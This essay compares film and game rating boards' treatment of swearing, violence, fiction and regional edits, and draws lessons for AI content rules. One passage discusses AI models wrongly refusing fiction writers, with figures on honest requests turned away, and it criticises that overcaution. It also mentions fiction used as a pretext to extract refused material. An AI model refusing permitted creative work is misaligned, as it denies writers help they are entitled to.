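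CARA puts ordinary parents on its board and supplements their judgement with surveys. The latest, the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), surveyed 1,502 parents in November 2025. They read short descriptions of imaginary films and scored each from 1 to 100, where 37 to 63 meant PG-13. A film without nudity, violence or swearing averaged 33, near the top of PG. Adding a nude painting or sculpture raised the average to 39, and a brief view of a woman's breasts raised it to 52.

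CARA's guide sometimes differs from these answers. It allows classical nude artwork in a PG film, although the surveyed parents put any nude artwork at PG-13. The raters may well judge this better, since they see the artwork on screen and the survey gave parents only a sentence about it.

Parents' views on the F-word depend on how the question is asked. In the Motion Picture Association's 2022 survey, *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings*, 62% of parents said, when asked directly, that the word was inappropriate in a PG-13 film. But when the same parents rated imaginary films, they split evenly between PG-13 and R for one with five F-words and nothing else objectionable. The first result suggests that CARA's limit of one is too generous, and the second that it is too strict. Someone at CARA therefore has to choose the number, because it can't be taken from majority opinion.

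### Do the standards drift?

Critics of the American system often accuse it of ratings creep, meaning that a category gradually admits stronger content. The 2004 Harvard study made the idea well known. Many press reports repeated a claim that the PG-rated comedy *The Santa Clause* had less sex, violence and profanity than its G-rated sequel. Decent Films' *Ratings Creep?* disputes this and points out that the original is about a family breaking up, which could upset many children more than anything in the sequel. A tally of sex, violence and swearing would miss that, just as a count of F-words misses the setting in which they are spoken.

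The evidence is stronger for violence. Researchers who coded 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006 found significantly more violence in the 1997 and 2006 films than in the 1988 ones, but no similar increase in other adult content. *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2013) reported a finding by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that gun violence in PG-13 films had tripled since the category began in 1984. The centre's *PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* concluded that some material that would once have earned an R now receives a PG-13. This matters because, as the centre's researcher Dan Romer pointed out, a five-year-old with a ticket can walk into a PG-13 film alone.

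The descriptors that CARA attaches to its ratings provide another measure. Researchers compared the descriptors of PG-13 films from 2003 with those of R films from 2000 and found that they indicated significant creep in sex and violence. This is weaker evidence than coding the films themselves, because a board can change how it words its descriptors without changing what it allows.

Joan Graves, who then ran the ratings board, accepted that films had become more violent. She argued in SHOOTonline's *MPAA defends movie ratings system* that films heavy with special effects, especially comic-book films, had introduced a less realistic kind of violence that was neither graphic nor brutal. If so, the number of shootings could triple without any single scene becoming stronger. To test her argument, a researcher would have to measure how much injury each scene shows and how realistic it looks, as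 well as count gun scenes.

A broader defence is that public standards change too. CARA's stated purpose is to reflect the current values of most American parents, so it would be failing if it kept the standards of 1984 after parents had abandoned them. Some survey evidence supports this. Movieguide's *Parents' Top Concern in Movies Has Not Changed* reports that only a quarter of parents in CARA's 2015 survey accepted the F-word at PG-13. In the 2025 survey, 43% did when asked which ratings suited a film containing the word. But when parents were asked more directly, the share who called the word inappropriate for PG-13 rose from 62% in 2022 to 70% in 2025, so it is hard to find a steady relaxation in these figures.

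The British evidence also suggests that public standards can hold steady or tighten. In the BBFC's language research, 30% of people said they used strong language more than they had five years earlier, but parents still didn't want more of it at the 12 rating. The 2023 consultation found more concern about violence than in 2019, so a board could not cite those viewers to justify becoming gradually more lenient on violence.

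American parents seem mostly content with film ratings. In the 2025 survey, 85% said the films they had seen in the past year were rated correctly. Of the 220 who had seen a film they thought was rated wrongly, 72% said the rating was too lenient and 12% said it was too strict.

Rating standards can drift in at least two ways without anyone deciding to change them. Raters may get used to strong material. When a filmmaker submits several versions of a film, CARA's chair can space out the screenings so that raters don't lose their sensitivity to the content. A rater who watches films for up to seven years could lose sensitivity in the same way, but more slowly. Exceptions can also accumulate until they become normal practice, as may have happened with the second and third F-word.

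A written limit on the number of swear words may slow this process. In the study of 45 films, violence rose under a flexible standard, while language, which is subject to a count, did not. But sexual content didn't rise either, and CARA judges most of that by context, so the count can't be the whole explanation. The BBFC's solution is to keep its standard flexible and change it openly. Anyone comparing a 12A from 2022 with a 15 from 2025 can look up whether the guidelines changed in between.

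### What this means for AI rules

A company writing an AI content rule has the same choice between a fixed rule, based on something countable, and a contextual standard, based on a judgement of the whole work. Suppose it wants to limit swearing in stories for twelve-year-olds. A limit of one F-word per story would be easy to explain, and a simple program could check a million stories against it. But the model would have to refuse or weaken a scene like the one in *The King's Speech*, and it could still write a story in which a father uses the word once, viciously, against his child.

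If the company instead told the model to avoid swearing that is aggressive or aimed at someone, the model could handle both stories sensibly. But it might also treat two similar requests differently, and users would find it as hard as Woolley did to learn why. Worked examples would help, as they do in the BBFC's guides and in OpenAI's Model Spec. The most useful are probably pairs with the same number of swear words but different ratings, because they show the model which difference matters and the company can use them as test cases.

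CARA's rule is a compromise between the two, with a fixed limit and a demanding procedure for exceptions. Its weakness is that even successful appeals leave little public record for others to learn from. When an appeals board lowered *Asteroid City* from R to PG-13, the Classification and Rating Administration's announcement, *CARA Appeals Board Overturns 'R' Rating for "Asteroid City"* (2023), named the people who had argued each side and added smoking and suggestive material to the descriptor. The descriptor still included the "brief graphic nudity" that had caused the R. In *Wes Anderson's Asteroid City successfully appeals R rating*, the entertainment site ComicBook.com could only guess that the nudity wasn't sexual. Appeals are also rare. The same article cites the association's 2018 figures, which show that 1.4% of films had ever gone to appeal and about 38% of those had succeeded,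 so roughly one film in 190 had won an appeal.

An AI developer could keep the fixed limit and keep better records of exceptions to it. The rule might allow one F-word by default and permit more only on listed grounds, such as a character swearing at himself. Each time the model used an exception, the system would log which ground applied. Reviewers could then read a sample, correct mistakes and publish the instructive cases. If exceptions had become much more common, rising from one story in a thousand to one in ten, for example, reviewers could see this and decide whether to change the written limit or enforce it.

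## How much does it matter that the content is fiction?

Rating boards are usually more lenient when violence happens in a setting that nobody could mistake for real life. A sword blow in a war between elves and goblins can get a lower rating than a blow with a kitchen knife in a family home. Nearly everything the boards rate as entertainment is fiction, so being fiction has little effect on a work's rating. Each board has its own way of judging how far the events are from the viewer's own life.

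### Degrees of fiction

The BBFC counts a fantasy, historical or comic setting in a work's favour, while a credible present-day setting can raise the rating. Setting can also affect how it treats offensive attitudes, as well as violence. In its guide to discrimination, the BBFC says its staff consider when a work was made, whether a historical setting provides context, and the intent behind the language. A racist insult from a slave owner in a drama about slavery may therefore be acceptable at a lower rating than the same insult from the likeable hero of a modern comedy.

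History can be grouped with fantasy because both are remote from a viewer's daily life, even though the events in a historical drama may really have happened.

PEGI's criteria consider both whether the victims look human and how realistic the violence looks. Unrealistic violence against fantasy creatures can be rated PEGI 7. The rating rises to 12 if the victims are human-like or if the violence against the creatures is somewhat more graphic, and to 16 if violence against human-like characters looks as it would in real life. A publisher can therefore lower the rating by changing either the victims or how their injuries look.

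The ESRB draws a similar distinction with its content descriptors. "Fantasy violence" covers human and non-human characters in situations that are easy to distinguish from real life. It can therefore apply to one human wizard throwing fireballs at another, whereas PEGI would take into account that the victim is human. "Intense violence" covers graphic, realistic-looking conflict and appears with the higher ratings.

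These approaches all concentrate on what appears on the screen. Germany's USK also considers the person watching it.

### Can a child keep its distance?

USK's raters try to judge whether players of a given age can treat the events of a game as unreal, an ability called distancing. The guiding criteria (USK, 2022) link distancing to a child's experience of life and media, which helps the child recognise a genre, follow a story and tell when a fight is meant as a joke. According to GamesMarket, USK amended the criteria from January 2025 to cover other risks, such as chat and in-game purchases.

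The age categories depend on what raters expect children to handle. Six-year-olds are only starting to separate the game from reality, so any fights at USK 6 tend to be abstract or look like a fairy tale. According to USK's *Approved without age restriction*, conflict at USK 12 must be "clearly recognisable as fiction for 12-year-olds". Sixteen-year-olds can handle more intense violence, but the game still needs unrealistic or non-violent parts that let them step back. Games are rated 18 when they are so intense and convincing that even sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds may struggle to step back from them.

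Raters have to consider the youngest players in each category and children who are more vulnerable than average, for example because they have experienced violence or social isolation, though not extreme cases. A game can therefore get a 16 rating even if most fourteen-year-olds would have no trouble with it.

USK gives unusually detailed guidance on what makes it easier or harder for children to distance themselves from a game. A game that copies a real place is more realistic, even if the developer changes the name. But a historical battle is usually further from a child's life than a school, a shopping centre or a housing estate. Children could therefore find it harder to distance themselves from a fight in an invented school than from one in a real war, although a detailed, first-person version of the war would raise its own concerns.

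USK also defines "human" broadly. Aliens and monsters can count if they behave like individuals and, above all, if they appear to suffer. Germany's criminal law on depictions of violence is narrower and considers only whether a figure looks human. USK's raters also consider violence against animals, because animals can suffer too.

The pace of a game also matters, because a player who has to react constantly has less chance to step back from the game. This is a particular concern in games for young children. The table applies these criteria to four imaginary games in which the player hits opponents with an iron bar.

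| Opponents and setting | What makes distancing easier | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Toy robots on a racetrack | Abstract figures that can't be hurt | Constant time pressure |
| Soldiers at a medieval siege | A world remote from the child's own | Human opponents |
| Aliens who beg for mercy | Invented creatures on an invented planet | Opponents who appear to suffer |
| Pupils in a school corridor | Only the drawing style, if it is abstract | A familiar place and human opponents |

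The approach is more sensible than simply dividing fantasy from realism, but it depends on assumptions about what children can do at each age. USK bases these largely on the work of the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who described how children's reasoning and moral judgement develop in stages. USK acknowledges that these stages don't match its age categories exactly, and that research no longer supports a simple, direct link between media and a child's personality.

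Fiction can also frighten people who know it isn't real, including adults. USK allows for this by asking whether children can cope with a threatening scene emotionally as well as understand it. A dark, oppressive game with no relaxing passages could fail that test even if children know that ghosts don't exist.

### When a fictional setting gives no protection

Some limits apply no matter how unreal the setting is. Japan's board, CERO, has an adult category, Z, but refuses to rate games that exceed its limits on extreme content. Dismemberment of human bodies is the best-known obstacle. *The Callisto Protocol* is a horror game set in a prison on one of Jupiter's moons, but the bodies in it are human. In 2022, its makers cancelled the Japanese release because they couldn't get a rating without changes they were unwilling to make.

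The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess certain obscene, pornographic images of children, including drawings and computer-generated pictures of children who don't exist. Critics object that nobody has to harm a child to make a drawing. Supporters reply that abusers could use such images to encourage abuse or to groom a real child. That danger, if real, doesn't depend on whether the child in the picture exists.

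Australia's rule on drugs depends on what the player gains. Its guidelines don't allow even an R 18+ game to connect drug use with incentives or rewards. In 2018, the Classification Board refused to rate *We Happy Few*, which is set in an alternative 1960s England where people take an invented drug called Joy to stay cheerful. The board decided that taking Joy made the game easier and that this amounted to a reward. A separate review board later overturned the refusal and gave the game an R 18+.

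The same thing happened to *Disco Elysium*, a game about a detective with a serious drink and drug problem, in 2021. The Classification Board refused it a rating, but the review board gave it an R 18+ after finding that regular drug use also harmed the player's progress. The two boards judged the same material in each case, which shows how much the rule depends on interpretation.

One reason to treat rewards differently from the rest of a story is that the player receives them too. When the fictional character takes Joy, the game becomes easier for the player. If games teach players to associate drugs with success, a fictional setting won't necessarily prevent it. That argument is fairly weak for Joy, because nobody can buy it and an easier level is very different from a real drug's effects. It would be stronger for a realistic game that rewarded players for taking a real drug in a realistic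 dose.

### Nazi symbols in German games

Germany long treated Nazi symbols differently in games and in films. Using a swastika, an SS rune or a Hitler salute in public is generally a crime there, whatever the person intends. The ban is meant to keep the symbols taboo, according to *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service. An exception called the social adequacy clause covers uses that serve purposes such as art, research, teaching or reporting on history, so a war film can show Nazi uniforms with their original insignia.

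Games didn't benefit from the clause for about twenty years. In 1998, a Frankfurt court considered *Wolfenstein 3D*, in which the player shoots Nazis while escaping from a castle. The court held that games could not display the symbols in any form, without examining whether a game could be art, according to Gamepressure's *Swastikas and other Nazi symbols are no longer censored in German games*. USK then assumed that no game could qualify under the clause, so even an anti-Nazi game had to remove symbols that a similar film could keep.

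From 9 August 2018, USK's committees could decide case by case whether a game qualified for the exception, as game (2018), the German games industry's trade association, announced. The wording of the law stayed the same, but the youth-protection authority of the German states had reinterpreted it after years of campaigning by the industry. USK's managing director, Elisabeth Secker, told reporters that films had long had this freedom and that games now "rightly" had it too, according to Rappler.

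The headline of DW's *Germany lifts video game swastika ban* (2018) makes the change sound broader than it was. The criminal law still applies to games, and a publisher has to persuade USK's committee that the symbols belong in its particular game. Even if USK rates the game, prosecutors may still disagree.

USK's raters assess games with Nazi content in two steps. They first consider whether the game glorifies or trivialises Nazism, weighing the protection of young people against artistic freedom. If it does, they can withhold a rating. If the game passes, they decide which age groups it could harm. A critical treatment of history, a satire that exposes the ideology, or a wholly fictional dystopia can count in its favour. Raters also look at what the player can do and whether the player's character is clearly fighting the Nazis.

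A fictional dystopia that works as a warning for an adult could confuse a nine-year-old and excite a fifteen-year-old. An adult who plays a game about a German victory in the Second World War knows that it didn't happen. A young child may not, and USK warns that children often lack the knowledge to separate an invented story from the history behind it. Teenagers may know the history but find Nazi symbols attractive because they are forbidden.

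The change also removed an inconsistency that was hard to defend. A game may let the player join the wrong side, which is a good reason to worry more about games than films, but also a reason to examine what each game allows. The total ban made that examination impossible, and it applied equally to games in which the player defeats the Nazis and games that celebrate them.

### Information that works outside the story

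The BBFC is cautious about detailed portrayals of criminal or dangerous techniques, especially when the details are new to most viewers. The same concern applies to self-harm and suicide. A sympathetic character or a moral ending doesn't remove the risk, because a viewer can still copy the method. This distinction between a method and the story around it is especially useful for AI.

Most violence in fiction doesn't teach the audience a technique that works in real life. If a wizard kills a dragon with a spell, nobody watching learns how to kill anything. But if a burglar in the same film defeats a common type of lock and the camera shows each step, the technique works on real locks even though the burglar is fictional.

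One way to apply the distinction is to imagine removing a passage from its story. A description of a victim's fear would mean little without the characters, but instructions would be as useful as before. This is why a very bloody chapter may be safe to write while a calm, bloodless one with instructions may not be. The test misses some harms, because a scene with no usable detail can still make self-harm look attractive, which the BBFC also considers.

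Novelty matters because familiar information adds little danger. Almost every adult knows that a brick can break a window, so showing it doesn't make a film more dangerous. A rating board can also see exactly how much a film reveals, but a chatbot may add detail with each reply. Its developer therefore has to consider everything it has supplied in the conversation, including earlier parts of the story.

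A realistic thriller needs some factual detail, and a writer may reasonably resent being treated as a suspect. But the story usually needs less detail than it seems to. Readers have to believe that a character can break into a bank, but they don't need to be able to do it themselves. The writer can convince them by showing that she is calm, experienced and irritated by her assistant.

### Why short clips get less benefit from context

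The BBFC is also stricter with trailers than with complete films. Difficult material that a film can justify over two hours may be unacceptable in a two-minute trailer, which has no time to explain who the characters are or what the violence leads to. The audience also hasn't chosen to watch the film being advertised. Someone who came to see a gentle comedy may be shown a horror trailer first.

British law on images of imaginary children contains a similar idea. It exempts images that are part of a film the BBFC has classified, but the exemption ends if someone extracts the images and the evident purpose is sexual arousal. The extracted images are unchanged, but they are no longer part of a film that gave them another purpose.

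German courts are strict about symbols that appear without much context. Apart from the exception for art and history, a person may use a Nazi symbol to express opposition to Nazism, but the opposition must be completely clear at first sight. A swastika in a rubbish bin passes this test, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. In 2022, a Bavarian court ruled against a cartoon of a soldier associated with Israel whose reflection wore a swastika armband, because viewers would have to think about the picture before they could recognise any opposition to Nazism.

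This standard is hard for satire to meet, because satire often depends on making people think. The standard is easier to defend for a symbol on a poster than for one in a long novel, where the author has room to make the purpose clear.

Like a film trailer, a request to an AI model often shows a scene with little of its context. A novelist may have spent 300 pages preparing for a murder but paste only one paragraph into a chatbot. Adding a summary of the plot and the surrounding chapter helps the model judge the scene, although it usually can't verify that the novel exists.

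### What AI rules allow in stories

OpenAI's Model Spec treats fiction as one of several contexts that can justify sensitive material. In the 27 October version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to produce erotica or extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. Only OpenAI can change this rule, not users or outside developers. The later revisions described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern other subjects, including teenagers.

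The exception for art is narrower than it first appears, because asking for a story evidently isn't enough to qualify, even though a story is presumably a form of art. In one worked example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write a romantic version without explicit details. The published rule doesn't specify what would qualify, and it's fair to ask how the model is supposed to recognise a serious novelist. OpenAI has acknowledged the demand for a "grown-up mode" and was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings.

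Fiction overrides milder rules more easily. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, that request overrides its default against swearing, even if the user doesn't mention swearing. This is similar to how the BBFC uses context, since the character and setting explain the language.

The Model Spec also lets a model translate, summarise or correct a passage the user supplies, even if the model would normally refuse to write it. OpenAI reasons that a translation adds little risk because the user already has the text. But the model must not fill in missing parts or improve dangerous details. A novelist could therefore get help with the grammar of a very violent chapter, but not necessarily with writing its ending.

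Rating boards have no equivalent of this rule because they don't help make the films they judge. The rule is practical for writers who have a draft, but less useful to those who want help starting one. It may also seem arbitrary, since the model can polish a sentence it would have refused to suggest.

Some limits remain whatever the context. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, thezvi writes that only sexual content involving minors is prohibited completely among the Model Spec's three tiers of content. When OpenAI announced that version, it committed to letting people explore and create but refused ever to provide detailed instructions for building a bomb. This closely matches the BBFC's distinction, since a story can show a character building a bomb without including a working manual.

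Propaganda is harder to divide in this way. The Model Spec prohibits content that praises or promotes violent extremism, but it allows factual or critical discussion in contexts such as news, history and education. A model may quote a line of antisemitic propaganda to explain why it is harmful, if the answer clearly identifies it as propaganda. It should not write a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State group, even with a disclaimer.

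A novel about radicalisation falls between these examples. Its readers need to understand why a lonely young man finds a recruiter persuasive, so a feeble speech would spoil the book. But a persuasive speech could also recruit real people, just as a detailed technique in a thriller could work in real life. The writer can reduce the danger by tying the speech to the character, for instance by having the recruiter exploit the young man's quarrel with his brother. That would probably also make the fiction better, since a speech that reads like a general pamphlet could come from any recruiter.

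People also use fiction as a pretext to get material that a model should refuse. A developer can make the model stricter about stories, but this mostly affects honest writers. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for violent fiction, of which 100 are pretexts. If it refuses 90 of the pretexts and 5% of the genuine requests, it turns away 495 honest writers, more than five for every pretext it catches. Checking for usable instructions would turn away fewer honest writers, because most violent scenes don't contain any.

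Developers' general test results don't show how often models wrongly refuse fiction writers. In 2025, OpenAI reported early results on how well its models followed the Model Spec in a broad range of situations, and found both progress and room for improvement. A model could do well on such a test and still refuse too many crime writers. To measure wrongful refusals, researchers would need to collect realistic requests from writers, have experienced editors and safety specialists decide which were acceptable, and report wrongful refusals separately from harmful answers. If the two were averaged, a model that avoided harm by refusing almost everything dark could still score well.

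### Is role-play different from a story?

In role-play, the user takes part in the events, and the model answers in character and addresses the user in almost every line. USK's criteria suggest that this could make it harder for the user to keep a distance from the fiction. USK treats a player's ability to act, and to see the effects of those actions, as an important difference between games and films. It also notes that vulgar language can have a stronger effect when a game addresses the player directly.

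OpenAI makes a similar distinction for teenagers. It says that since December 2025, its principles for users aged 13 to 17 have required models to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play. The word "immersive" suggests that an ordinary story with a fight in it is still allowed. A fifteen-year-old might get help writing a battle scene for school, but not role-play a soldier while the model plays the enemy.

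This is stricter than German game ratings, at least for older teenagers. A sixteen-year-old in Germany can buy a violent shooter if the conflict is recognisably fictional and the game offers enough distance from it. OpenAI's principle, as summarised, makes no such exception for recognisable fiction, such as a comic duel between wizards.

The extra caution is partly justified. A rating board can examine the levels, pauses and ending that a game's developer has designed. A role-play has no fixed ending, and the model can adapt the story to the user's own fears and interests, which may make it more absorbing. But a text conversation also lacks the blood, noise and time pressure that concern USK, and the user can think for as long as he likes before replying. Without evidence on how teenagers experience violent role-play, refusing it entirely is probably too blunt. Developers could better distinguish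 the wizards' duel from an attack at the user's own school by asking, as USK does, whether the setting is familiar, whether opponents suffer and whether the player has opportunities to step back.

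## How do publishers change a work to suit each board?

A film distributor usually knows which rating it wants before a board sees the film. A dinosaur adventure for families needs a 12A in British cinemas, because a 15 would exclude everyone under 15. If the distributor submits the finished film and gets a higher rating than it wanted, it may have only a few days to re-edit the film before release. The British board (BBFC) therefore sells advice on films that are still in production.

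### Asking before the film is finished

According to the BBFC's *Advice Services*, a company can send in a script, or an early version in black and white with half the sound missing. The board replies with the likely rating and, if the company wants a lower one, suggests changes that might achieve it. Advice costs less than a formal rating and doesn't bind the board, because a scene can have more impact in a cinema than in a rough version. In America, CARA's raters ignore any early opinion from their chair.

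The Bond film *Casino Royale* went through this process in September 2006. According to the BBFC's account, *Casino Royale*, the board's director and senior examiners thought the film would fit the 12A the distributor wanted, except for a scene in which the villain ties Bond naked to a chair with no seat and beats him. The distributor cut part of the scene and got the 12A.

A cut made for a first release doesn't have to be permanent. In 2012, an extended home version restored some of the missing material. The BBFC rated it 15 because the longer view of Bond's suffering went beyond what a 12A allowed. The distributor resubmitted that version in 2026 for the film's twentieth anniversary in cinemas.

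When a distributor changes a film to follow the BBFC's advice, the BBFC publishes a note of what changed, as it promises to do in *Advice viewings*. The changes described in these notes are often small.

| Film | What the distributor changed | Likely rating without the change | Rating obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spectre* (2015) | Reduced one violent scene and the aftermath of another violent act | 15 | 12A |
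| *Tenet* (2020) | Removed shots of a man kicking a woman | 15 | 12A |
| *Smurfs* (2025) | Lengthened one bleep | PG | U |
| *Paranthu Po* (2025) | Removed one "motherf**ker" | 15 | PG |
| *The End of Oak Street* (2026) | Removed strong injury detail | 15 | 12A |
| *Minions & Monsters* (2026) | Removed one mild swear word | PG | U |
| *Forgotten Island* (2026) | Removed some injuries and dangerous behaviour | 12A | PG |

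Flickering Myth reported that nine seconds were cut from *Tenet*. The BBFC's *Spectre* (2015) records that the board had seen an unfinished version of the film and expected to rate it 15. Viewers could partly hear a bleeped word in *Smurfs*, so Paramount made the bleep longer, according to the BBFC's *Smurfs* (2025). The dangerous behaviour in *Forgotten Island*, an animated comedy, involved a knife, fireworks and references to tattooing. Melon Farmers' *BBFC Cuts by the Year* (2026), a list on a fan site that tracks film censorship, quotes the board as saying that it has no policy on tattoos but considered this one dangerous to copy.

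None of these changes seems to have damaged a story, although nobody outside the production can be sure. The notes cover only changes that followed a viewing, so there is no record of, for example, a screenwriter leaving out a stabbing because she knows the studio wants a 12A.

### Cut, accept, appeal or withdraw?

Once the distributor knows what is keeping a film from a lower rating, it can make the cuts, accept the higher rating, appeal or withdraw the film. *The King's Speech* won its appeal in Britain without any dialogue being cut. Cuts are the most common choice in the published records, partly because no note is written when a distributor accepts a 15.

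The BBFC calls a cut optional if the uncut film could have had a higher rating. Warner Bros. chose to cut *The End of Oak Street*, in which dinosaurs attack a suburban family, for a lower rating. The BBFC's *The End of Oak Street* (2026) notes that an uncut 15 was available. The cinema version is about five seconds shorter than the uncut Blu-ray, which is rated 15, so adults have to wait for the disc to see the missing shots.

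The distributor of the Indian thriller *Good Bad Ugly* gave British audiences a choice of versions immediately. It obtained a 15 for the uncut film and, a few days later, a 12A for a version with less blood and swearing and no drug misuse. Cinemas could offer the 12A to families and the 15 to adults. Distributors don't do this for most films, presumably because two versions complicate the schedule and a family might buy tickets for the wrong one.

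Melon Farmers' *BBFC Cuts by the Year* (2025) and its list for the following year include 20 films from 2025 that distributors cut or altered to get a lower British cinema rating. All but *Smurfs* were Indian. The 20 films were about 1.5% of the 1,315 cinema features the BBFC rated that year (BBFC, 2026). One possible reason so many were Indian is that Hollywood studios already aim for a PG-13 at home, which usually brings a film close to a British 12A. Indian distributors may also receive the finished film much closer to its release. The distributor of *Apoorva Puthranmar* got a 15 on 9 July 2025, cut about ten seconds, and got a 12A two days later.

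Cutting a film doesn't always get it a lower rating. Six of the 20 films still received a 15 after their distributors cut them to try for a 12A. One was *8 Vasanthalu*, a drama that lost a scene of sexual threat and some bloody violence. Australia's board gave another, *Jolly LLB 3*, an advisory M without any cuts. The fan site may have matched some notes to the wrong version, since the supposedly cut *Azadi* runs exactly as long as the uncut Irish release. But if the list is broadly right, these distributors removed material and still didn't reach the younger audience.

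Some changes are compulsory whatever the rating. In *Marching Powder*, a 2025 comedy, a child appeared in the same shot as explicit material on a laptop. British law on indecent images of children made this a problem, so the distributor digitally replaced the pictures on the laptop, without shortening the film. In the same year, the board required cuts to *Thriller: A Cruel Picture*, a 1973 Swedish film, before it could receive any rating, because explicit shots of real sex in scenes of sexual violence made rape look appealing.

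### Changing a work in one country

An edit made for one country can be small. The comedy *Ali G: Who Iz I?* (2026) is 13 seconds shorter in Britain, where the BBFC required a cut under the Protection of Children Act. Ireland's board passed it uncut for over-16s. The Irish and Australian boards gave *Smurfs* their mildest rating with the original bleep, so Paramount had no reason to change it in those countries.

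Games can take much more work to change. *Wolfenstein II: The New Colossus* (2017) is a shooter set in an America under Nazi rule. It came out before German raters began to accept Nazi symbols in some games, so Bethesda, its publisher, made a separate German version. Artists replaced the swastikas and removed Hitler's moustache, and the characters addressed him by another name. The dialogue also obscured that the regime's victims included Jews. Several German critics thought this was worse than losing the symbols, because a game about fighting Nazis had become vague about what the Nazis did.

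German players knew they were getting a different version, since the press compared the two in detail and Bethesda blocked the international one in Germany. After the rules changed, the next game in the series, *Wolfenstein: Youngblood* (2019), went on sale there in both versions.

Capcom, a Japanese publisher, dealt with gore in its 2023 remake of *Resident Evil 4* by selling two versions in Japan. The milder one has CERO's D rating, for players 17 and over, and the bloodier one has the adult Z rating. The Z version has the letter in its title, so buyers can tell the two apart without looking for a notice online. Capcom had to prepare and support both versions, but the series sells well enough in Japan to justify the extra work.

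### Changing it everywhere

In 2008, the Australian board refused to rate *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. Players could take drugs, called chems, to strengthen their characters. The board objected that the pictures of these invented drugs and the way characters took them made them resemble real ones, according to Shacknews' *Fallout 3 Australian Ban Lifted Following Significant Changes to Drug Content*. Australia had no adult rating for games at the time, so the publisher couldn't accept a higher rating.

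Fallout 3's publisher, Bethesda, renamed the drug morphine "Med-X" in every country. Its vice president Pete Hines explained that the drug didn't need a real name because the game's other drugs already had fictional ones. In Engadget's *Bethesda* (2008), he denied that anything else had changed and said other territories had raised the same concern. Australia was therefore probably the main cause of the change, but not the only one.

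The Australian board described the revision differently, telling reporters that the new version had significantly reduced the reward for taking drugs. A new name alone wouldn't do that, since Med-X would still help the player as much as morphine had. The board may have meant that the game no longer rewarded the use of a real drug, or Bethesda may have made changes that Hines didn't mention. Players could at least learn about the new name before release. MCV's *Fallout 3s Aussie cuts go global* reported that Hines told Edge Online the company wanted to avoid confusion between territories.

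*DayZ*, an online game about surviving among zombies, already had an Australian MA 15+ rating for its download version when a distributor applied to sell it on disc. According to the Australian Classification Board's *Media statement—classification history of the game Dayz*, the distributor disclosed that players could smoke a cannabis joint to restore their health. Smoking raised a character's food and water levels. The board treated this as a reward for drug use, as it had with Joy in *We Happy Few*, and refused classification on 4 June 2019. It then withdrew the download version's rating.

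By then, Australia had an adult rating for games, R 18+, but the board would have allowed the cannabis at that rating only if smoking it had given the player no benefit. Without any cannabis, the game would fit MA 15+. The developer, Bohemia Interactive, chose to remove the cannabis worldwide, and the game received the MA 15+ rating in August.

Bohemia changed *DayZ* worldwide mainly because people in different countries play together. In Video Games Chronicle's *DayZ being modified globally following Australian ban*, the studio explained that it didn't want to separate Australians from everyone else. If one player could heal herself with an item that didn't exist on her friend's computer, the two could hardly share a server. Most players lost something they had never used, because the cannabis hadn't yet reached the version they were playing, according to TechRadar's *DayZ is being banned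 in Australia* (2019). But the Australian rule also removed it for adults in other countries, who had no say in that rule.

A company's rules can spread in the same way. *Ready or Not* is a realistic police game that first appeared on PC. When it came to consoles in July 2025, its developer, Void Interactive, put underwear on naked hostages, removed some pools of blood and stopped players from dismembering corpses. A girl who had convulsions in one scene now sleeps instead, according to TheSixthAxis' *Ready or Not team tries to reassure PC players*. The console makers wanted more changes than the ratings boards did. Insider Gaming reported that the game already had adult ratings from ESRB, PEGI and USK.

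Void applied many of the changes to the PC version too, so that PC and console players could play together and future updates would have fewer bugs. It published comparison images, but there was still a backlash. PCGamesN's *Ready or Not dev makes statement on controversial changes* counted about 4,700 negative reviews on Steam after the announcement. Void had argued that most players wouldn't have noticed the changes if it hadn't announced them. That may be true, which unfortunately gives other developers a reason not to disclose theirs.

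Werner's *Devs have changed the realistic shooter for PlayStation and Xbox* reported that the developers assured PC players they could undo the changes with player-made modifications (mods). Console owners had no such assurance.

### Withdrawing and coming back

A publisher may decide that the version a board would accept isn't worth selling. The makers of *The Callisto Protocol* cancelled its Japanese release, saying that changes would spoil the experience players expected, and offered refunds for advance orders. The game stayed intact elsewhere, but adults in Japan couldn't buy even a cut version in local shops.

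A film can also become unavailable because the law changes. The BBFC gave *To Kill a War Machine*, a documentary about the campaign group Palestine Action, an uncut 15 rating in June 2025. A month later, the British government banned the group under terrorism law. The board revoked the rating on legal advice, because showing the film would probably now be a crime. Its makers took down the online version and explained why. Editing the film could not easily have solved the problem, since the group was its subject.

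Refusals can also be temporary. In 2009, the Australian board refused to rate *Left 4 Dead 2*, a zombie shooter, because of its violence. Valve, the developer, appealed and lost. Meanwhile, it released a local version without the severed limbs and heads, in which bodies disappeared as they fell. Players complained that the missing bodies made the game less convincing and made it harder to see what they had hit.

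Australia introduced an R 18+ rating for games in 2013. Valve resubmitted the uncut version of *Left 4 Dead 2* the following year, got that rating, and released it in Australia. The violence was the same as in 2009, but the board now had an adult category for it. For *We Happy Few* and *Disco Elysium*, a review board overturned the first decision without any change in the rules. A publisher that can wait may therefore do better than one that permanently changes its game.

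The new rating didn't end refusals, and *DayZ* was among the games refused. The Conversation's *Australia bans video games for things you'd see in movies* (2019) reported at least four refusals in three months and noted in its headline that players could get the games anyway.

### Why do some changes stay local?

Publishers first consider how much a second version costs. A film distributor can cut five seconds once and send the result to British cinemas, but an online game may receive updates for years, and the developer has to test each one on every version. Shared servers make this harder because all the players need compatible copies.

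Market size also matters. A publisher may withdraw instead of paying for an edit if a country accounts for few sales, while a larger market makes a special version easier to justify. A small country can still change a game worldwide when the edit is trivial. For example, Bethesda renamed a drug because of Australia, even though Australia wasn't its largest market.

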